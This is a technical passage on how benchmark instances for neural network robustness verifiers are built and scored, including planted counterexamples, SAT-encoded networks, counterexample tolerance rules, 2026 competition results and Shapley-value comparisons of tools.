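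The networks have at most 200 hidden neurons, yet three of the five verifiers failed on 12 instances. Not all of these failures were timeouts. The averages count each timeout as the full 600 seconds allowed, and PyRAT's average is too low for more than five timeouts, so its other failures must have ended in "unknown" or an error. The totals combine all fractions and network sizes, so they don't show how much of the difficulty came from the distance to the critical radius.

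The eight false counterexamples across all the constructed families came from Marabou (five), NeuralSAT (two) and nnenum (one). Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances and report that setting ε to 0.999 times the exact radius triggered them in several verifiers.

### A bug on the other side of the radius

The same program can produce instances that are certain to be non-robust by setting ε above the exact radius. In a separate test with such instances, Troxell and colleagues found a bug in a popular verifier, which they don't name.

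The bug was in how the verifier handled "or" conditions. An input is a counterexample to robustness if class 1 wins, or class 2 wins, or any other wrong class wins. A verifier can check these cases one by one, but it should return "robust" only after ruling out all of them. This verifier's preliminary mixed-integer programming step instead returned the result of the last case it checked. If an earlier class could win but the last one couldn't, the verifier reported a false proof of robustness. The developers have since fixed the bug.

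Radii just above the critical one are good for exposing this mistake. There, usually only the nearest wrong class can win, so the last case is probably impossible. At a much larger radius, the last class may also be able to win, and the routine would then give the right answer by accident. A benchmark made only of robust instances could not have revealed the bug, because "robust" would always have been correct.

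### Why exact radii are limited to small networks

The exact program takes more work than an ordinary robustness query. It has to find the nearest counterexample for every wrong class and prove that none is nearer, so it can't stop once the sign of the margin is certain, as an ordinary query can. It also needs values of l and u that hold over the whole search region. Because the radius is not known in advance, this region is usually larger than the final ball, and more neurons are unstable over it.

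Experiments in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* indicate how much this can matter, although they use a fixed radius of 0.1. On one MNIST network, the solver took an average of 0.08 seconds per image when l and u were computed for the ball, and 56 seconds when they were computed for all valid images. Replacing l and u with a single constant for both directions raised the average total time, including the time to compute bounds, from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

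The solver's tolerances also limit how precisely we know the radius. Gurobi, for example, stops by default when its best solution is within 0.01% of the proved optimum, so the true critical radius could be up to 0.01% smaller than the reported one. This hardly matters for an instance at 0.999 times the radius, but at 0.9999 times the radius, the uncertainty is as large as the margin that should make the instance robust.

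By default, Gurobi also accepts a switch that is within 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1. If u is 100, a switch at 10⁻⁵ lets an inactive neuron output 0.001, so loose bounds can make the result less accurate as well as slower to compute. A careful benchmark builder would tighten these settings and take fractions of the solver's proved lower bound on the radius. For non-robust instances, the builder can check the result independently by running the network on the solver's counterexample.

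### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues train networks to contain counterexamples at chosen points. They therefore know that the instance is non-robust without computing a radius, even if no verifier can find a counterexample.

1. Generate random inputs with random labels, and fix ε at 0.2 or 0.5.
2. For half of the inputs, pick a point near a corner of the ball, where every coordinate has moved by at least 98% of ε. This will be the planted counterexample.
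3. Train the network with a loss that has two parts. One part pushes the score of the wrong class at the planted point above that of the correct class, but only until it leads by 0.01. The other is adversarial training, which teaches the network to resist the perturbations that PGD finds.
4. Attack the trained network with a much stronger version of PGD, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks. Keep only the planted counterexamples for which every attack fails.

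The two parts of the loss work against each other. Zhou and colleagues capped the lead at the planted point because a large lead would make the counterexample easier to find. They also found that training on new perturbations often undid the network's resistance to old ones, so they kept the perturbations from the last 300 rounds of training.

Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 stayed hidden. They occupy very small regions. On two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, moving a planted point by an average of 0.00026 or 0.00073 per coordinate restored the correct answer. The other inputs have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every instance is non-robust.

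Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, with 100 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported false proofs on two of the four networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its mean. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which returned wrong bounds without warning when neighbouring patches overlapped or left gaps. The developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, on two vision transformers and one network with tanh activations. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, though neither could run the transformers.

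The pooling error also shows why agreement between verifiers is weak evidence that their answer is correct. Two leading tools gave the same wrong answer because they shared a component, and a majority vote could have accepted that answer. Rounding is unlikely to explain the error, since the training aimed for a lead of 0.01, far larger than typical rounding errors.

A planted counterexample tests the soundness of a verifier's proofs only if the verifier can't find it. In the original tests, the verifiers also failed to find most of the planted counterexamples. The 2026 competition used a new version with 60 instances that the α,β-CROWN team proposed. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck, the runner-up, found 39, so for these two tools the benchmark had become mostly a test of their attacks. It still revealed errors, with eight incorrect results from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN.

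### Encoding formulas with known answers

Edoardo Manino designed SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, by generating 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables and translating each into a network with one hidden layer. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the benchmark has known answers of both kinds. ReluSplitter gives a known answer only if the answer to the original problem was already known.

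The translation resembles the one in the hardness proof by Katz and colleagues. Each input stands for a variable and can take any value from 0 to 1. One output reaches 1 only if all the clauses hold. The other is positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1, and the specification requires it to be at most 0. A function such as

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

has the required behaviour for one variable: it is 0 at both ends of the range and positive in between.

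The unsatisfiable formulas should be fairly safe from rounding error. An input close to a true-or-false assignment still violates some clause almost completely, so a small error can't make it a counterexample. In the satisfiable formulas, each counterexample is an isolated point. The second output is exactly 0 there and positive at every nearby point, so a verifier that returns 0.999999 instead of 1 has not exactly met the specification.

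Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, solved all 100 instances. CORA solved 99 and got the other one wrong. SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal verifier, gave 14 incorrect results here and none on any other benchmark in the main track. These networks don't resemble trained classifiers, so the benchmark is better suited to finding errors than to predicting performance.

### What counts as a counterexample

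Most competition instances have no answer known in advance, so the organisers have to judge the counterexamples that tools submit. In earlier years, they accepted small violations of the specification to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that this can change the problem. Accepting inputs up to τ outside the ball in effect raises the radius from ε to ε + τ. An instance whose critical radius lies between these two values is robust as written but non-robust with this tolerance. One tool could then prove robustness while another submits a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct.

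The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on the submitted point with a fixed version of the same software. If the outputs satisfy the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any tool that claimed a proof. If they miss by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the point still gets full credit, but the result doesn't count against tools that answered "robust".

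The two-neuron network illustrates the rule, with points that have x₁ = 0:

| ε | Submitted x₂ | Inside the ball? | Margin | Result under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14990 | −0.14990 | Yes | 0.00020 | Incorrect |
| 0.14998 | −0.14998 | Yes | 0.00004 | Correct with tolerance |
| 0.14998 | −0.15002 | No | −0.00004 | Incorrect |
| 0.15002 | −0.15002 | Yes | −0.00004 | Correct |

The instance is robust at ε = 0.14998, but an input tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would have allowed the point at −0.15002 and made the instance non-robust.

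Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. The reference software also rounds, so a point very close to the boundary could pass with one version and fail with another. Fixing the version makes the verdict reproducible, but the verdict still depends on the software. For future rounds, the organisers plan to explore using known answers where they exist. In the longer term, they want tools to submit proofs of robustness that others can check.

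### How close ε can usefully go

A robust instance near the critical radius is a fair test only if its minimum margin is clearly larger than the tolerance on the outputs. Close to the critical radius ε*, the minimum margin is roughly

g(ε* − ε),

where g is the rate at which it falls as the ball grows. To keep it above 10⁻⁴, ε must stay at least 10⁻⁴/g below ε*. In the two-neuron network, g is 2, so the distance is 0.00005, or 0.03% of the critical radius.

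The same fraction of the critical radius can be safe on one network and too close on another, because networks differ in the scale of their scores. For illustration, suppose that the minimum margin falls in a straight line from its value at the centre to zero at ε*:

| ε as a fraction of ε* | Minimum margin if the centre has 10 | Minimum margin if the centre has 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
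| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

A floor on the minimum margin is therefore a better rule than a fixed fraction. A floor of 0.001, ten times the competition's tolerance, would allow a fraction of 0.99 on both networks but 0.999 only on the one with larger scores. This is consistent with the false counterexamples that Troxell and colleagues saw at 0.999. Instances with margins below the floor can still test how verifiers handle rounding, but they belong in a separate benchmark because a failure on them may have little to do with the proof search. For a non-robust instance, the builder can choose ε large enough to include a known counterexample with a margin below −0.001.

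Most radius searches stop well before rounding error matters. For example, Bosman and colleagues used steps of 0.002, which is 5% of a critical radius of 0.04. When unanswered queries already leave a gap wider than the step, a finer search only adds more radii with unknown answers.

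## How the choice of instances changes a comparison of verifiers

When two verifiers run on the same benchmark, the difference between their totals of solved instances is the number that only the first solves minus the number that only the second solves. Instances that both or neither solve don't change this difference because they add equally to both totals. For the same reason, instances that every tool or no tool solves can't affect the ranking of a larger group.

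The radius largely determines how many instances fall into these two groups. In the following invented example, verifier A has tighter bounds and verifier B has a better attack. Both run on the same 100 images at four radii. Each sum is the number of proofs plus the number of counterexamples.

| ε | Robust images | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
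| 0.03 | 80 | 65 + 10 = 75 | 42 + 18 = 60 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 15 + 40 = 55 | 5 + 65 = 70 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

The verifiers tie at the smallest radius, where every proof is easy, and at the largest, where every counterexample is easy to find. At ε = 0.03, most images are robust and A solves 15 more instances than B. At ε = 0.05, most are non-robust and B solves 15 more than A. Each verifier solves 330 instances over all four radii, so the totals show neither difference.

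Suppose also that A proves every image that B proves, and that B finds every counterexample that A finds. Then at ε = 0.03, both solve 52 images, neither solves 17, only A solves 23 and only B solves 8. Only the 31 images that exactly one verifier solves give evidence about which ranks higher. If each of these were equally likely to be solved by A or by B, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 8 would occur about 1% of the time. Adding images that both solve wouldn't change that figure.

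Easy instances can still reveal wrong answers and differences in speed, and an instance that doesn't separate two strong tools may separate two weaker ones.

### Scores in the 2026 competition

Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout or "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which cancels 15 solved instances. Tools that finish within the time limit get no extra points for speed. On one ACAS Xu instance, α,β-CROWN took 2.4 seconds and NNV took 98, and both received 10 points. The organisers dropped the time bonus in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

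The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up these scores. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight. One solved instance in Cersyve, a set of 12 instances about control systems, is worth 90 times as much as one in safeNLP, a set of 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers. For example, the verifier Bright solved 2,048 instances, more than NNV or CORA, but finished behind both because 937 of those were in safeNLP.

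Rescaling also means that easy instances bring the scores closer together. In the invented example at ε = 0.03, B would score 80, but adding another 100 images that both verifiers solve would raise its score to 91. Instances that no verifier can solve don't change the scores, but they use up the available time, since the rules cap the total of a benchmark's time limits at six hours.

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The table shows the four leading tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline that came ninth of 13.

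| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Score (of 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved every instance on ten benchmarks, which contain 1,804 instances. More than half of the track therefore couldn't affect the order of the top two. These instances did separate other tools. On one of the ten benchmarks, which concerns the stability of controllers, PyRAT solved only 8 of 80.

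α,β-CROWN's lead of 65.4 points over Vibecheck depends on few instances. The largest part, 38.9 points, comes from a traffic-sign benchmark on which α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. That benchmark tests three images on each of three networks, at five radii per image. A counterexample at one radius is also valid at every larger radius, so the difference of 14 instances could come from as few as three images. α,β-CROWN also gave a single wrong answer on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples, which reduced its lead by 27 points compared with answering "unknown".

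### What SuperSimple shows about easy instances

SuperSimple solved 46% of the track using only PGD and quickly computed bounds, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the non-robust instances were therefore easy for a standard attack, but SuperSimple could not prove most of the instances that the leading tools proved.

Some benchmarks leave little room for better methods to show an advantage. On MalBeWare, a malware classification benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances. On the CORA team's benchmark, it solved 147 of 180, and the best tools solved 152.

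However, 823 of its 1,551 solved instances belong to safeNLP. On the other 23 benchmarks, it solved 32% of instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 91%. Its overall figure of 46% therefore depends heavily on the size of safeNLP.

SuperSimple's failures are also weak evidence that an instance is hard. It ran without a GPU, so it could run out of time on a large network before it finished computing the bounds. It has no result on a benchmark from Collins Aerospace, though seven other tools solved all 62 instances. SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, as α,β-CROWN does, so the instances it does prove are easy for that family of methods but not necessarily for a reachability tool.

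A benchmark with easy instances can still be realistic. A user whose problems resemble those in safeNLP may need only a simple tool, and would benefit from knowing that.

### Choosing images at a fixed radius

A benchmark builder can keep ε fixed and remove easy instances by choosing the images. The α,β-CROWN team did this for three of the 2026 benchmarks. For CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, which use large image classifiers with 100 and 200 classes, the team drew random test images and removed those that plain CROWN could prove robust. It kept some images with counterexamples, about 18% in CIFAR100, to help detect false proofs. For the vision transformers in the ViT benchmark, at ε = 1/255, it removed images that a similar bound could prove robust and images for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 attempts of 100 steps each.

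Konstantin Kaulen, who also wrote SuperSimple, chose instances by running time for a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. It uses the six networks from certified training whose timeout rates appeared earlier, each at its training radius. Kaulen sampled from those α,β-CROWN runs, which covered 10,000 test images per network, in four bands:

| α,β-CROWN's running time | Instances per network | Total |
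|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
| Timeout | 3 | 18 |

These are the competition results on the four benchmarks, again as proofs plus counterexamples:

| Benchmark (instances) | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 (200) | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 104 + 33 | 88 + 31 | 0 + 33 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 100 + 36 | 75 + 35 | 0 + 35 |
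| ViT (200) | 123 + 0 | 111 + 0 | 63 + 0 | 70 + 0 | – |
| Challenging Certified Training (60) | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 16 + 4 | 6 + 10 | 0 + 11 |

On its own, the CROWN filter disadvantages tools that start with CROWN's bound, including α,β-CROWN. It removes images that CROWN's bounds prove robust, even if PyRAT's don't, and keeps images that PyRAT's bounds prove robust but CROWN's don't. The filter therefore favours tools that can improve on CROWN by optimising the bounds or splitting, or that use a different kind of bound.

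The proposers' other choices may also favour their own tool, α,β-CROWN. They selected the networks and time limits, and they used CROWN during training, which may keep the networks well suited to related bounds. The table can't separate these effects from the strength of the tool. Still, Vibecheck solved one more TinyImageNet instance than α,β-CROWN, so proposing a benchmark doesn't guarantee first place.

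A PGD filter removes the instances on which a tool could score points with a simple attack. On CIFAR100, SuperSimple scored 20.6 using counterexamples alone, and a PGD filter would probably have removed most or all of those instances. The filter favours tools that are good at finding proofs, but also tools that report false proofs. On ViT, ACT reported 200 proofs, which the benchmark can hardly test. That count was worth a score of 100, so α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs scored only 61.5. On CIFAR100, ACT proved only 35 of the 200 instances.

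Sampling instances by α,β-CROWN's running time biases the comparison both for and against it. During sampling, α,β-CROWN solved 42 of the 60 instances and timed out on 18. In the competition, where the time limit averaged 360 seconds, it solved 38. Another tool could fail on any of the 42 instances that α,β-CROWN had already solved, much as MIPplanet could fail on the sets graded with BaBSR. Only the 18 timeouts gave other tools a chance to solve instances that α,β-CROWN had not. Reporting results for each running-time band would separate these two effects, which the total combines.

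The bands also overrepresent hard instances. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the 60,000 original runs, so α,β-CROWN's 63% success rate is a poor measure of its ordinary performance on these networks. If benchmark builders published the number of runs in every band, readers could reweight the results to match the original mix.

### One radius on 79 networks

Developers in the competition can tune their tools' settings to each benchmark. To study what a user would get without such tuning, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with default settings. They tested 100 images on each of 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks from the verification literature, allowing an hour per instance. Their main radius was 0.012, which an earlier version of the study, *Critically Assessing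 the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, describes as a median of the radii found in the literature.

For the ReLU networks without max-pooling, each row of the next table covers 2,500 instances:

| Data set and tools | Solved by at least one | Solved by all | Robust | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five CPU tools | 1,913 | 42 | 1,744 | 169 |
| MNIST, three GPU tools | 2,308 | 948 | 2,180 | 128 |
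| CIFAR-10, five CPU tools | 972 | 0 | 26 | 946 |
| CIFAR-10, three GPU tools | 2,364 | 1,048 | 102 | 2,262 |

At the same radius, over 90% of the solved MNIST instances were robust, while over 95% of the solved CIFAR-10 instances were non-robust. The MNIST totals therefore mainly measure how well a verifier proves robustness, and the CIFAR-10 totals mainly measure how well it finds counterexamples.

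No verifier was best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Among the GPU tools, β-CROWN, a core part of α,β-CROWN, solved the most MNIST instances (2,247), while BaDNB solved the most CIFAR-10 instances (2,332, compared with 1,828 for β-CROWN). Among the CPU tools, VeriNet led on MNIST and Neurify on CIFAR-10.

König and colleagues also tested eight other radii, from 0.004 to 0.04. On MNIST, Marabou solved far fewer instances than most of the other CPU tools at small radii, but matched or beat them at large ones. This is a real case of the reversal in the invented example. On CIFAR-10, the tools' relative performance changed much less with ε.

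### What Shapley values add

A total doesn't show whether two tools solve the same instances. One way to measure this is the marginal contribution, the number of instances that would become unsolved if one tool were removed from the group. For a tool v in a group V, it is

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v),

where s is the number of instances that at least one tool in the group solves. In the invented example at ε = 0.03, A's marginal contribution is 23 and B's is 8. The measure can undervalue similar tools. If two tools solve exactly the same thousand instances, both have a marginal contribution of zero, even if no other tool can solve any of them.

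The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a tool's marginal contribution over every order in which the tools could join the group. For counts of solved instances, this amounts to giving each solved instance one point, split equally among the tools that solve it. In the example, A's value is 52/2 + 23 = 49 and B's is 52/2 + 8 = 34. An instance that every tool solves adds the same amount to each value, so it still doesn't affect the ranking.

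For the GPU tools on MNIST, both measures appear below as shares of the total over the three tools:

| Verifier | Solved | Share of marginal contributions | Share of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

β-CROWN solved the most instances, yet almost all of them were also within reach of another tool. MN-BaB's share of 0.69 looks impressive but refers to very few instances, because β-CROWN had solved all but 61 of the 2,308. The Shapley values give a more balanced picture, with β-CROWN and MN-BaB nearly equal.

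Because verifiers differ in which instances they solve, splitting the time between two of them can solve more instances than giving it all to one. On CIFAR-10, with an hour per instance, Neurify solved 915 instances and VeriNet solved 841. Running both for half an hour each solved 963.

Shapley values depend on which tools are in the group, and they don't correct a biased choice of instances or explain why a tool failed. BaDNB's 1,312 failures on MNIST were all technical errors, such as unsupported network structures, so they don't show how well its search works. The study also ran the CPU tools through a common interface that contained an outdated version of VeriNet. In a later version of the study in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) adds that even leading verifiers sometimes give different answers for the same instance.

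When König and colleagues applied the same measures to the 2022 competition, β-CROWN dominated the other GPU tools almost completely. They attribute the contrast mainly to the number and variety of networks, since the competition had only 17 for this kind of problem. Tuning is another plausible cause, because developers who see a benchmark in advance can fix the errors that caused so many failures in the study with default settings.

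### Tuned radii and radii from use

Tuned radii make better use of limited computing resources. With them, OVAL21 needed only 30 instances to separate strong tools from weak ones. But success at these radii doesn't predict success at the radius a user needs.

The networks behind Challenging Certified Training show why performance at a chosen radius matters. For two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, Ladner and colleagues give the share of test images that α,β-CROWN proved robust and the share on which it timed out:

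| Network | Proved robust | Timeout | Possible range of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The ranges overlap, so the results don't show which network is more robust at this radius. A verifier that solved the instances that timed out would settle the question. We couldn't answer it from good results at radii tuned for each image, because those radii could all differ from 2/255.

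Instances can also be hard for different reasons. Near the critical radius, the main obstacle is the tiny remaining margin. At a radius taken from an application, a verifier may time out even when the margin is comfortable, because the network is large and its bounds are loose. Improving a verifier on one kind of instance may not improve it on the other.

Developers comparing two splitting rules have good reason to use tuned radii, while someone choosing a tool for an application needs a random sample of inputs at the radius the application requires. A benchmark can include both sets of instances if it scores them separately, as De Palma and colleagues did.

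### Ways to make comparisons fairer

Searching with several verifiers instead of one reduces the bias. A builder could divide the images among three or more verifiers, use each to find the radii for its share, and compare any two verifiers only on instances whose radii were found with a third. The number of searches stays the same, but each comparison uses fewer instances. Verifiers based on the same library should count as one, because the same instances tend to be easy for both. None of the 2026 benchmark descriptions mentions a search with several verifiers.

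Using several verifiers only to remove instances has a different effect. When Duong and colleagues filtered their GDVB benchmark this way, they removed instances that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB solved quickly but kept any that only VeriStable, their own verifier, could solve quickly.

Reporting results over a range of ε would show reversals like Marabou's, but it takes a lot of computation. The study with nine radii used about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. A coarse grid with smaller steps near the change from robust to non-robust, which Bosman and colleagues used for warm-starting, puts more of the runs where the tools are likely to differ. The results should appear as a curve, because a total depends on which radii are in the grid. Five of the radii in the nine-radius study were 0.012 or less, so easy MNIST proofs have a large weight in its combined totals. Troxell and colleagues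 suggest also reporting difficulty profiles, so that readers can distinguish timeouts with different likely causes.

Held-out instances prevent developers from tuning a tool to the exact test. In the 2025 competition, participants had to choose their tool's parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. But developers can still tune a tool to a familiar network even if the images are new, and some benchmarks, such as ACAS Xu, have no new instances to hold out because they use the same networks and properties every year. Networks that developers have never seen would be a stronger test, especially now that new tools can appear quickly. Vibecheck, for example, took two months to build with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Held-out instances also don't remove the bias from a radius search, because the new instances come from the same search.

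To track progress over several years, a benchmark should keep the same instances. Ladner and colleagues propose scored benchmarks for this purpose. ACAS Xu shows how useful a fixed set of instances can be. Some of the original runs never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, so it can no longer rank those three by the number of instances solved. A benchmark for tracking progress should therefore start with many instances that no tool can solve, even though those instances can't yet distinguish between tools.

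A benchmark for ranking current tools needs regular renewal, and even making instances harder may not distinguish the best tools for long. The 2026 ReluSplitter benchmark contains networks modified to be harder to verify, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 120 instances. NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94, so the benchmark still separated the tools below the top two.
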